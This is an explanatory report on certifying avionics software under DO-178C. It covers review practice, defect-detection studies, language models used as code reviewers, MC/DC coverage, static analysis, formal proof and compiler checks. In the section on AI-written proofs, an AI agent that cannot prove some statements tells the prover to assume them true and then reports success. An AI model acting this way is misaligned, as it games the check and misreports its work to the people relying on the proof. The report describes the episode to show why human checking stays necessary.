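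The FAA deliberately began with a modest case. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, used a small neural network to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. The function is level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins documented the network's design, training data and test results, and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would show compliance.

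ARP6983/ED-324 is late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and supporting documents are due in June 2027. According to the committee's 2025 slides, the first issue will go no higher than level C and cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before entering service and do not change afterwards.

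The European rules are unfinished too. EASA published its first proposed regulations on AI in November 2025 and closed the comment period in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published a second proposal, which would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) issued a draft of its next concept paper, which adds systems that learn by trial and error and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

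Research has gone further than the rules allow. An FAA report of July 2026, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, works through the case for a level A neural network that helps align an aircraft with the runway. It uses Overarching Properties, an alternative to fixed lists of objectives in which the manufacturer argues that the stated requirements capture what the system needs, that the product meets them, and that anything in the product beyond them does no unacceptable harm. The third property serves the purpose of tracing code back to requirements. Since nobody can pick out the unrequested parts of a neural network, the report gives examples of requirements that guard against the effects of its unpredictable behaviour.

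## Review by people who did not write the software

Filling in a trace table takes human judgement, and under DO-178C people review the work at nearly every step. They start with the project's plans, then review the high-level requirements, the architecture, the low-level requirements, the source code, the test cases and the test results.

### What a reviewer does

Suppose one engineer has written HLR-1, the rule for deploying the ground spoilers, and a colleague has to review it. The colleague gets HLR-1, the system requirement it came from (SYS-1), the project's standard for writing requirements, and a checklist. Most of the checklist's questions come from DO-178C's objectives, including whether HLR-1 does what SYS-1 needs, whether it is accurate and agrees with the other requirements, and whether a tester could tell if the program meets it.

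A code reviewer checks whether line 41 implements LLR-1 and follows the coding standard, and whether any calculation could overflow or use a value before the program has set it. A reviewer of test cases checks whether they include abnormal inputs and whether the expected results come from the requirements, because expected results copied from the program's output would make every test pass. A reviewer of test results looks for unexplained failures.

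The review record normally includes the exact version of the item reviewed, the reviewer's name, the checklist answers, each problem found and how the author resolved it. The version matters because a later change to the code can make the review out of date.

As Rapita Systems notes, DO-178C does not define reviewer independence beyond the basic rule that authors do not verify their own work, but an international group of certification authorities gave further guidance in a position paper, CAST-26. Where DO-178C requires independence in testing, whoever writes the tests for a set of low-level requirements should not have written the code that implements them. The standard and the guidance still allow the author's closest colleague to review the work.

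A tool may replace the second person if it does an equivalent check. If nobody will verify the tool's output, the manufacturer must first qualify the tool by showing that it can be trusted for that job on that project. For example, to qualify a tool that checks that no routine calls itself, engineers would specify what it must detect and then run it on code that breaks the rule in known ways. This would not qualify the tool to make other judgments, such as whether touching down on one leg counts as landing.

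### Quality assurance and the authority's audits

Quality assurance staff check that the project follows its own plans. They check whether each review took place before the next step began, whether the reviewer was eligible and used the right checklist, and whether the author closed every problem. They don't usually repeat the technical review, so they can find a missing review more easily than a bad one.

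The certification authority reads some of the same material. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011) described four audits, which engineers call "stages of involvement".

| Audit | Usual timing | What the authority examines |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | After the developers have completed and reviewed most plans and standards | Whether following the plans would satisfy every objective |
| Development | When at least half the requirements, design and code is complete and reviewed | Requirements, design, code, review results and problem reports |
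| Verification | When at least half the verification and test data is complete and reviewed | Test cases, results, coverage and evidence for qualified tools |
| Final | After the final build and the developers' own conformity review | The exact contents of the build and the summary of how it complies |

According to Rapita Systems' *SOI #4*, the authority also looks for evidence at every stage that quality assurance has been active. At the final audit, it may ask the developers to rebuild the software, load it and repeat tests to show that they can reproduce the results they reported.

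The FAA no longer prescribes this sequence. It deleted part of the chapter in 2017 to allow more flexibility. Under its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), the number of audits, "if any", depends on the software level, the novelty of the design, the applicant's experience and other factors. The FAA may also delegate audits to designees, people it authorises to act on its behalf.

Auditors work mainly by sampling, which is much better at finding common bad habits than single defects. Suppose a project has 4,000 review records and an auditor picks 30 at random. If one record covers an item with a missed defect, the auditor has a 0.75 per cent chance of picking it. If a tenth of the records show that the reviewer skipped the checklist, the chance of picking at least one of them is about 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 per cent. Audits therefore help mostly by keeping reviewers careful.

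### How many defects reviewers find

Formal review of this kind goes back to IBM in the 1970s. Fagan's 1976 paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* recommended a team of about four: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. Each member first studies the material alone. At the meeting, one of them, usually the coder, explains it piece by piece while the others look for errors. They record each error and leave the solution for later. The moderator issues a report within a day and checks that the author has dealt with every problem. If the corrections changed more than 5 per cent of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

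Fagan's checklists contained specific questions, such as whether the program tests every value a keyword can take and whether an interruption could destroy a queue of waiting work.

The best-known result comes from a business program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. Inspections of its design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit testing found another eight per thousand, and acceptance testing and six months of use found none, so the inspections had found 82 per cent of the known errors. But this was one program with no comparison group, and the total excludes any errors not found by the end of those six months. Fagan also reported that inspected code in an IBM operating system had 38 per cent fewer errors in later testing than code that had gone through less formal walk-throughs.

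Programmers can also find many of their own mistakes. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) drew on records from a course that teaches programmers to measure their own work, and reported that their design reviews caught 53 per cent of the defects introduced during design. Some of the defects in Fagan's 82 per cent might therefore have turned up if the programmers had reread their own work carefully. The benefit of a second person is in finding the defects that the programmer would still have missed, and Fagan's figures don't count those separately.

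Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, found universal agreement that inspections detect defects, but uncertainty about whether they are worth their cost. They were already helping to run an experiment on a live project, which they reported with Carol Toman in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (1997). It covered 88 inspections over 18 months at Lucent Technologies, where professionals were writing a compiler for telephone-exchange software. The researchers randomly chose the size of each inspection team and drew its members from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

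Only 18 per cent of the issues recorded at the meetings were true defects. Another 60 per cent concerned readability or coding style, and 22 per cent needed no change. For every thousand lines, the typical inspection found 12 defects and took 22 person-hours. At that rate, 100,000 lines would take 2,200 person-hours, more than a year's work for one person. The researchers could not say what share of the defects the teams had found, because nobody knew the total.

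### Reading speed

For systems software, Fagan suggested preparing at about 125 lines an hour and inspecting at about 150. At those rates, each person would spend about two and a half hours preparing to inspect a 300-line unit, and the meeting would last two hours, which was Fagan's limit for a session because teams found fewer errors after that.

The best evidence on review speed comes from Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*. They analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) whose developers had reviewed their own work, and controlled for factors such as the developers' ability. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers found nearly two-thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews.

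The amount of code in one review may also affect how many defects reviewers find. A software vendor's study described by CMCrossroads found that reviewers reported far fewer defects per line in reviews of more than 200 lines. Reviewers may have tired, or the larger changes may have contained more routine code with fewer defects.

### A second, third and fourth reviewer

In theory, each extra reviewer finds fewer new defects than the one before. Suppose a program has 100 defects, and each reviewer has an independent 50% chance of finding each defect that a reviewer could find. The table gives the expected number of defects found by at least one reviewer.

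| Reviewers | All 100 defects can be found | 25 defects are invisible to every reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 38 |
| 2 | 75 | 56 |
| 3 | 88 | 66 |
| 4 | 94 | 70 |

If some defects are invisible to everyone, no number of similar reviewers will find more than 75.

In a study by Porter and colleagues, teams of two reviewers found more defects per line than single reviewers, but teams of four did no better than teams of two. The study did not test teams of three, but it cites an earlier, uncontrolled comparison that found no difference between teams of three, four and five.

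This was not because the extra reviewers duplicated each other's work. In the typical inspection, no two people found the same defect while preparing, and members of large teams prepared as well as members of small ones. But the larger teams rejected more of the reported issues at their meetings, and the researchers suspect that some of these were real defects. Only 13 inspections used a single team of four, so the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

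For a level A program, giving a third or fourth reviewer a different job seems better than having everyone work through the same list. For example, a pilot could look at unusual landings while a hardware engineer looks at failed sensors. The experiment did not test this, but the researchers concluded that better ways of detecting defects may matter much more than how reviewers are organised.

### Estimating how many defects the reviewers missed

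The overlap between two reviewers' findings can also help estimate how many defects they both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of a fish population. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and count how many fish in the next catch have marks.

Suppose reviewers A and B read the same code separately. A finds 20 defects, B finds 15, and 10 of the defects are on both lists. B has found half of A's defects. If B also found half of all the defects in the code, and that half came to 15, there must be 30 altogether:

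estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The two lists contain 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different defects, which leaves an estimated 5 unfound.

The calculation assumes that B is as likely to find a defect that A missed as one that A found. Suppose the code also has 10 defects that matter only when the aircraft lands on one leg, and neither reviewer thinks of that case. Their lists don't change, so the estimate is still 30 defects with 5 unfound, but the code has 40 defects with 15 unfound. The estimate is also too low, though by less, whenever the defects that are hard for one reviewer to find are also hard for the other.

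The estimate can also be too high. If reviewer A concentrates on timing and reviewer B on arithmetic, they might find only 2 defects in common, which would give an estimate of 150. If they find none in common, the formula divides by zero. Porter and colleagues tried capture-recapture and abandoned it, partly because their reviewers often found completely different defects.

A high estimate of remaining defects is still a good reason to review the code again, but a low one is weak evidence that the code has few defects left, particularly if the reviewers have similar backgrounds.

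### How reviews go wrong

| Problem | Signs in the records | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rushed reading | A reviewer covers 1,200 lines in an hour, or approves dozens of items just before an audit | Smaller reviews and a limit on lines per hour |
| Signing without reading | Every box is ticked, with no findings in review after review | Have someone else repeat a sample of the reviews |
| Too much attention to style | Many comments on names and layout, none on what the program does | Run a style-checking tool first |
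| Dismissing real defects | Reviewers report problems that never reach the final list | Record the reason for each rejection |
| Sharing the author's assumptions | Reviewers check the code closely but never question the requirement | Add someone from another discipline |

A good review can produce no findings. At the rate in the Lucent experiment, reviewers would find three or four defects in a 300-line unit, but carefully written flight software may have fewer. Twenty reviews in a row with no findings would be a good reason to ask the reviewer what they had checked.

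Assumptions that the reviewer shares with the author are the hardest problem to detect, because the review records can still look excellent. A reviewer who, like the author, pictures an aircraft landing evenly on both landing gear legs could spend hours on the Warsaw spoiler logic and approve it. Reviewers can guard against this by writing down the situations they expect the software to handle before they read the author's version. This might reveal a case the author forgot, unless the reviewer forgot it too.

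### Language models as reviewers

Programmers now use language models to write code faster than people can review it, so many teams also use models as reviewers. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to review 1,000 past changes to open-source programs. Each change had a bug that people had later confirmed, but the models were not told this. The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, about five months older, did so 47.7 per cent of the time, so figures like these go out of date quickly.

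Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the changes went into the program. The researchers built the sample that way, so this share doesn't measure human skill. Together, the people and the best model found 82.1 per cent of the bugs. The model found 79.6 per cent of the bugs that people had caught but only 64.2 per cent of those they had missed. If the people and the model had missed bugs independently, the model would have found about the same share of each group, and together they would have found about 86 per cent of all the bugs. Some bugs therefore seem to be hard for both to find, although the researchers collected the two groups in different ways, which may explain part of the gap. The sample leaves out bugs that nobody has found.

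The models' bug detection fell by up to 25.5 per cent on 800 changes from a large company's private code. More of those bugs required knowledge of the project beyond the changed lines. Avionics code is also private, and whether it is correct often depends on sensors and equipment described elsewhere, so these lower results are probably the better guide.

Models can also repeat an author's mistakes when they rely on the author's notes. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both stated what the condition was supposed to do, but the code did something else. The models mostly read and searched, and only about 8 per cent of their steps ran code.

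Finding bugs that tests have missed is harder, and it matters more to a project that relies on both testing and review. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked three Claude 5.5 models to review 90 changes written by AI agents, all of which had passed a standard set of tests. Stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 of the changes were wrong. The models accepted 45 to 51 per cent of the wrong changes at the highest effort setting used, and 65 to 78 per cent at the lowest. They rejected correct changes much less often, in 27 of 315 reviews.

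The errors may be less serious than they seem, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter tests may have required something that the written task did not. Without those cases, the study no longer supports the conclusion that more effort helps. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes an AI review tool, though the results give little support for relying on one.

### Do different models miss the same defects?

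If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may repeat its mistake in the review. Another company's model may also miss the mistake, because different models often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models shared many errors even when they came from different companies. A model used as a judge also tended to overrate less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

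Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions by chance, so the researchers counted only agreement beyond that level:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

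A score of zero means two models agree no more often than expected by chance, given their accuracy. The researchers found that similarity rose as models became more capable, and that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. Both papers tested models that are now old on general-knowledge and reasoning questions, so they show a risk for code review but do not measure it.

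Studies of code also find that different models miss the same bugs. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared five models on 150 code samples. All five found bugs in 55 samples, and none found any in 19. If the models' successes had been statistically independent, 55 unanimous successes would imply that all five should fail on fewer than one sample. Combining two models' findings lowered the overall score, because the second model added false alarms but few new bugs. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, combining reviews from three different models worked no better than combining three reviews from one model.

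Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code and documentation written by one model and containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by that model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7 per cent. However, this was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Because the errors were planted, the test also did not measure whether a reviewer would miss the mistakes that the model that wrote the material makes naturally.

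Unclear requirements are a particular concern. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites work by Richter and Papadakis showing that models tend to interpret an incompletely specified task in the same wrong way. If "deploy after touchdown" does not specify how many wheels must touch, the model that writes the code and the model that reviews it may both default to the same number. The same could happen with models that write separate versions of a program.

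An aircraft manufacturer can still benefit from using a language model as an extra reader. If people carry out every required review in full and check whatever the model reports, the model replaces nobody and does not need qualification. To replace the second person with the model, the manufacturer would have to qualify it for that job by stating which defects it must detect and demonstrating that it detects them. The miss rates measured in 2026 would make this replacement very hard to justify for level A software.

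## Testing against requirements, measuring coverage and proving properties

After review, engineers run the program and compare its behaviour with the requirements. DO-178C sets the order of the steps. Engineers first write tests from the requirements, check that every requirement has enough tests, and run them. They then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised and investigate any parts the tests missed.

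The tests have to come from the requirements because a tester who starts from the code tends to take its behaviour as correct. Suppose the programmer of the spoiler controller had typed 27 knots instead of 72. A tester working from that line would expect the spoilers to deploy at 30 knots, and the test would pass. In *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* (Electronic Design, 2014), the head of a company that verifies avionics software argues that auditors should reject tests that a tool generated from the code's structure.

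### Normal-range and robustness tests

Software at levels A to D needs tests of its high-level requirements, and software at levels A to C also needs tests of its low-level requirements. Normal-range tests use inputs expected in ordinary operation, including values close to each limit. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) recommends at least three tests for a numerical limit: just below it, at it and just above it.

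The six tests in the spoiler example fall short of this. They use wheel speeds of 50, 72 and 100 knots, so all six would pass even if the programmer had typed 90 instead of 72. A seventh test at 73 knots, with idle thrust and no weight on the wheels, would expose the mistake.

Robustness tests use abnormal inputs and conditions, such as a failed sensor, a late signal or a badly timed restart. Suppose a broken wheel-speed sensor reads 6,000 knots in flight. Line 41 treats any speed above 72 knots as a sign of landing, so when the pilots reduce thrust to idle for the descent, the controller commands the spoilers up. HLR-1 does not specify what the program should do with an impossible speed, so a tester who tries to write down the expected result will discover that a requirement is missing.

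### Three measures of coverage

Structural coverage is a measure of how thoroughly the tests exercised the code. DO-178C uses three main grades of it:

| Measure | What the tests must have done | Software levels |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Executed every statement at least once | A, B, C |
| Decision coverage | Made every decision come out both true and false | A, B |
| MC/DC | Also made every condition both true and false, and shown that each one can by itself change the outcome of its decision | A |

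A condition is a true-or-false expression with no "and" or "or" inside it, such as "wheel speed is above 72 knots". A decision is the whole expression built from such conditions. Under DO-178C's definition, line 41 contains a decision even though it only assigns a value. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) reports that some engineers have instead claimed that decisions exist only where a program branches, which would make MC/DC easier to reach.

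Line 41 computes (A or B) and C, where A is weight on wheels, B is high wheel speed and C is idle thrust. A single test gives statement coverage of that line. Two tests are enough for decision coverage, for example one with A and C true and one with only A true. But a program that ignored the wheels and deployed the spoilers whenever thrust was idle would pass both tests, even though it would also deploy them during an ordinary descent.

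MC/DC requires at least four tests here, and T1 to T4 from the earlier spoiler example satisfy it. Testing every combination would take eight tests. In the table, TFT means that A is true, B is false and C is true.

| A, B, C | Correct result | In the MC/DC set? |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | True | No |
| TTF | False | No |
| TFT | True | Yes |
| TFF | False | Yes |
| FTT | True | Yes |
| FTF | False | No |
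| FFT | False | Yes |
| FFF | False | No |

TFT and FFT differ only in weight on wheels (A), and the result changes from true to false, so this pair shows the effect of that condition. FTT and FFT do the same for wheel speed, and TFT and TFF do the same for thrust. The program that checks only thrust fails on FFT.

A decision with n separate conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, but 2ⁿ to cover every combination, so the difference grows quickly as conditions are added. Hayhurst and colleagues describe avionics code with more than 36 conditions in one expression. With 36 conditions, MC/DC takes about 37 tests, while running all 69 billion combinations at 100 a second would take almost 22 years.

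For short expressions, though, leaving combinations out saves too little work to justify the risk of missing a fault. Suppose the programmer groups the conditions wrongly and writes "B or (A and C)". All four MC/DC tests still give the expected results, and they achieve full MC/DC on the wrong code. But the spoilers would rise during take-off as soon as the wheels passed 72 knots with the engines at high thrust. This is TTF, one of the four combinations that the MC/DC set leaves out. A tester who thought about why the thrust condition exists would probably include that combination.

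Hayhurst and colleagues also report counts for about 20,000 logical expressions in five pieces of level A equipment. About 81 per cent had one condition and 98 per cent had four or fewer, so nearly all of them would need at most 16 tests each to cover every combination. NASA's software handbook allows testing every combination, with MC/DC where that is impractical.

### Explaining a gap in coverage

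When the tests leave some code unexercised, engineers have to find out why. In the six spoiler tests the maintenance switch was off, so a coverage tool would report that the command in line 42 never ran. There are four usual explanations for such a gap:

| Explanation | How it could apply to line 42 | What the engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | A requirement covers the switch, but nobody tested it | Write the test from the requirement |
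| Missing requirement | Mechanics need the function, but nobody wrote it down | Write the requirement, assess its safety and test it |
| Dead code | No requirement covers it and nobody needs it | Delete it |
| Deactivated code | A requirement allows it only on the ground | Show that it cannot run in flight |

A hurried tester could close the coverage gap by turning the switch on and recording that the spoilers deployed. Coverage would rise to 100 per cent, but nobody would have checked whether the line of code should be there.

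Code generators can also cause gaps in test coverage. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes a drone program assessed against level B. In one file, the tests reached 62 per cent statement coverage and 39 per cent decision coverage. The code that the tests did not run included helper functions that the generator had added, such as a check for values that are not valid numbers.

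Investigating a coverage gap sometimes uncovers a coding mistake. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, the output should be true when A is true and exactly one of B and C is true. The programmer types B instead of A at the start of the expression. The four reviewed tests all pass, but the coverage analysis shows they do not fully exercise the "exactly one" part. An engineer who returns to the requirement to write the missing test should notice the wrong variable.

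### What the extra tests found on a satellite

Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, followed this procedure on the software that controlled the orientation of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite. The software had about 6,000 lines of C and ten operating modes. The testers first worked from the specification, using a simulator that simulated sunlight, magnetic fields and disturbances. These tests found several defects, including a threshold set a thousand times too high. The testers then measured MC/DC and wrote more tests to cover what the first tests had missed.

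Much of the unexercised code handled errors that the first tests had not simulated, such as a failed magnetometer. When the testers simulated a bad magnetometer value, the program crashed because it used a memory address it had never set. Another new test showed that an error in one sun sensor made the software discard the readings from all the sun sensors. That was acceptable for a brief interruption, but not if a sensor had failed permanently.

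The coverage analysis also showed that the software used the wrong figures for the satellite's resistance to turning after its solar panels opened. An early version stored the state of the panels as 0 or 1. The developers later gave each of the four panels its own bit, so "all open" became 15, but some code still checked for 1. The two sets of figures were similar enough that the simulations looked normal.

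This is good evidence that coverage analysis finds real defects that specification-based tests miss, but it is weaker evidence for MC/DC in particular, because decision coverage would also have revealed the solar-panel defect. Dupuy and Leveson describe one problem that only MC/DC exposed, and that problem would have done no damage. Only 11 per cent of the decisions had more than one condition, so the two measures were the same for the rest. This also limited the extra work that MC/DC required beyond decision coverage, although the coverage work as a whole took about 40 per cent of the testing time. Results from one satellite program don't show how often MC/DC would find more defects in avionics code with longer expressions.

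### Tests written only to reach coverage

Software tools can generate tests that achieve MC/DC without reference to the requirements. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues measured how many defects such tests find. They took four avionics systems made by Rockwell Collins, a spacecraft docking program and two parts of a medical infusion pump, and made 250 copies of each with one small mistake per copy. They then compared the generated tests with random tests of the same total length. The table gives the median percentage of faulty copies that each set of tests detected.

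| System | MC/DC tests, outputs checked | Random tests, outputs checked | MC/DC tests, internal values also checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8 | 93.4 | 96.7 |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3 | 78.2 | 100.0 |
| Cockpit display manager, part 1 | 18.6 | 36.0 | 88.6 |
| Cockpit display manager, part 2 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 96.3 |
| Spacecraft docking | 23.3 | 2.0 | 72.3 |
| Infusion pump, dose manager | 31.6 | 11.3 | 69.6 |
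| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5 | 14.6 | 78.9 |

When the researchers checked only the outputs, the random tests did better than the generated tests on all four avionics systems. The generated tests achieved 100 per cent MC/DC on the first part of the display manager but detected fewer than a fifth of its planted mistakes. The random tests did much worse on the other three systems, where most of the behaviour appears only after a particular sequence of inputs.

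The last column helps explain the poor results. The generated tests often triggered a mistake in the program, but later calculations hid its effect before it reached an output. Splitting line 41 in two can cause the same problem. Suppose the programmer computes "landed" as A or B, then computes "deploy" as landed and C. The tests TFT, FTF and FFT achieve MC/DC on each line separately. But the only test with high wheel speed has the thrust above idle, so wheel speed never affects the output. A program that ignored wheel speed would produce the right outputs in all three tests.

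Gay and colleagues also tried a stricter measure, observable MC/DC, which requires the effect of each condition to reach an output. Tests generated for it found 90.5 per cent of the planted mistakes in the first part of the display manager, up from 18.6 per cent. But these tests are harder to generate, and they still missed more than 40 per cent of the mistakes in each of the three non-avionics systems.

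Older versions of the two pump programs contained real defects. On the dose manager, only 1.8 per cent of the generated MC/DC tests failed, compared with 27.3 per cent of the random ones. On the alarm program, the two kinds of test did about equally well. Many of the defects were omissions, such as missing code to handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel an infusion, and coverage tools cannot measure missing code.

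The results show that an assessor can learn little from a coverage figure without knowing how the engineers chose the tests. They do not show that certified avionics has weak tests, because these generated tests would not satisfy DO-178C. Coverage was slightly useful as a check on existing tests. When Gay and colleagues used MC/DC to select from a pool of random tests, fault detection on vertical flight guidance rose from 76.6 to 81.9 per cent.

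Testing and coverage analysis also find only some of the problems that verification finds. An article in Communications of the ACM reports on 13 projects, totalling 250,000 lines of code, in which engineers worked backwards from existing software to write its missing documents. They found 77 per cent of the recorded problems by reading and analysis, but the count includes mistakes in comments and documents, which no test could reveal.

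### Data and control coupling

Two routines can each pass their own tests and still fail when combined. At levels A to C, DO-178C requires engineers to confirm that the tests have exercised both data coupling, where one part of a program depends on data from another, and control coupling, where one part influences whether or when another runs.

Suppose one routine calculates wheel speed in metres per second and passes it to line 41, which expects knots. The tester of line 41 supplies speeds in knots, and the tester of the other routine checks for metres per second, so both sets of tests pass. On the aircraft, line 41 reads metres per second as knots, so wheel speed counts as a sign of landing only above 72 metres per second (140 knots) instead of 72 knots. A control-coupling mistake might run line 41 before the routine that filters the weight signal, so each decision would use an old value.

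The solar-panel defect on HETE-2 was a mistake of this kind, because one part of the program stored the panels' state in a format that another part could no longer interpret. Tests of isolated routines tend to miss such defects because the tester, rather than another routine, supplies the input data and puts it in the format the tested routine requires.

Romanski told Electronic Design that his company therefore runs even its tests of single routines inside the complete program: "The software that flies is the software that is tested." The company still has to check that the tests exercised every exchange of data and every call between routines. In *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*, Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska (2015) describe a tool that helps with this analysis. They developed it while verifying an Airbus control system, and the authorities accepted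 the method for level A.

### Static analysis

Static analysis tools examine a program without running it. Simple ones search for suspicious patterns, such as reading a variable before setting it. These tools are useful, but a clean report does not show that the program has no such mistakes. A sound analyser covers every possible run of the program and reports every place where a given kind of mistake might occur.

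One common method, abstract interpretation, tracks the range of values each variable could take. In the runway example, the analyser might be given a range of airport heights from −1,300 to 14,500 feet and a storage format that holds 0 to 65,535. Negative heights don't fit the format, so the analyser reports an error without a test at Schiphol. It would report no error if an engineer had entered the range as 0 to 15,000 feet.

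Sound analysers raise false alarms because they simplify. If a variable lies between 0 and 400, a basic analyser may calculate a range of −400 to 400 for the variable minus itself, although the answer is always zero. Engineers then have to examine each alarm or make the analyser more precise.

Airbus has used a static analyser called Astrée, which French researchers designed for flight-control software. In 2003 it analysed 132,000 lines of C from the A340's primary flight controls in 80 minutes. It showed that the program could not divide by zero, overflow a number or read outside an array. Airbus has used other analysers to calculate the longest time a program can take and the most working memory it can need. Tests are poor at finding these limits because the worst case may need a rare combination of inputs. Static analysis can also find defects in software that has already been through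 DO-178B verification, as it did on the C-130J transport aircraft.

### Proving that code meets its requirements

Formal proof can establish that a routine avoids certain errors and that it produces the right result. Engineers first write the requirement as a mathematical contract. For the spoiler rule, the contract would be that deploy is true if and only if thrust is idle and either weight is on the wheels or wheel speed is above 72 knots.

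*AutoICE* (2025) describes the steps in Frama-C, a set of tools for checking C programs. Frama-C compares the code with the contract and produces a list of logical statements that must all be true if the code is correct. Automatic provers then try to prove each statement for every possible input. If a prover fails, engineers change the code or the contract, or give the prover extra information.

The six tests miss all three mistakes in the controller above, but the mistaken versions cannot be correctly proved to meet the contract. With 90 in place of 72, the contract fails at 80 knots. With the conditions wrongly grouped, the contract fails during the take-off run. With line 42 in the program, it fails when the maintenance switch is on.

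DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, allows proof to replace some reviews and some tests of low-level requirements. The manufacturer must show that the method is sound and justify every assumption. Structural coverage measures tests, so it does not apply where proof has replaced them. The manufacturer must instead show that the proof covers every requirement, that the requirements are complete, and that the code has no unintended data flows or dead code. Some tests must still be run on the aircraft's actual computer, because a proof about source code does not cover the hardware.

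For some level A software on the A380, Airbus engineers wrote low-level requirements as contracts and used a tool called Caveat to prove that the code met them, instead of testing individual routines. They still tested the integrated software. This division makes sense because small routines are the easiest to prove, and tests of the whole program exercise things that the contracts omit.

Those omissions can be serious, because the proof of the spoiler rule would still hold if another routine supplied the speed in metres per second or if the sensor were broken. A proof would not have helped at Warsaw either, because the mistake was in the specification. A compiler mistake could also mean that a proof about the source code does not hold for the compiled program.

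### Proofs written by AI

Writing proofs has traditionally taken specialists too long for most projects, but in 2026 AI agents greatly reduced the effort required. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write security software in SPARK, a language for high-integrity programs, and prove properties of it. The agents produced most of a collection of almost 78,000 lines, and the SPARK prover confirmed all 49,280 logical statements it generated. For one encryption method, Philipp supervised the agents for about six hours, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work.

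Most of these proofs established only that the software had no run-time errors, and some defects survived. In one program, an agent swapped two fields in the calculation of a secret key, and the prover accepted the code because no contract specified their order. Philipp discovered the mistake when the program failed to exchange encrypted messages with software from another source. When an agent could not prove some statements, it instructed the prover to assume they were true and then reported success. Philipp caught this by reading the code, so someone still has to check what a proof assumes.

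In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. They used AI agents to write the proofs and checked the compiled machine instructions against a detailed model of the processor, so they did not have to trust the compiler. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, for a system with 6,657 lines of code.

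Nobody has to read those 1.6 million lines, because a proof checker verifies each step. The same applies to *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), in which an agent proved part of a compiler correct and the researchers wrote none of the formal proof. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that general coding agents could do such work better than systems built specifically to write proofs. An aircraft manufacturer would find this use of AI much easier to justify than a language model acting as reviewer, because it would have to trust the checker, the contract and the assumptions, but not the model that wrote the proof.

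None of these projects involved aircraft software, and control software also has to act in time. The xv6 proof shows that the system stays within certain limits, but not that it will do anything. A proof that the spoilers never rise in flight would also hold for a controller that never raised them. The manufacturer would need a separate proof or test to show that the spoilers rise soon enough after touchdown.

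## Checking the compiled program against its source code

Reviewers read source code, and most proofs and coverage measurements concern source code too. But the aircraft runs object code, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source. If the compiler makes a mistake, much of this evidence is about a different program from the one the aircraft runs.

Testing considerably reduces the risk from compiler errors, because engineers run the tests on the compiled program. If the compiler had turned "above 72 knots" into "below 72 knots" in the spoiler controller, tests T2 and T3 would both fail. Compiler errors are harder to catch in object code that the tests never run, or run only with inputs that happen to give the right answer.

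### How the two can differ

Compilers, like other large programs, have defects. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a five-line C function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255. When compiled with the compiler supplied with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1, the function returned true at every optimisation setting. A processor would get the same result if it read the eight bits of 255 as the signed number −1.

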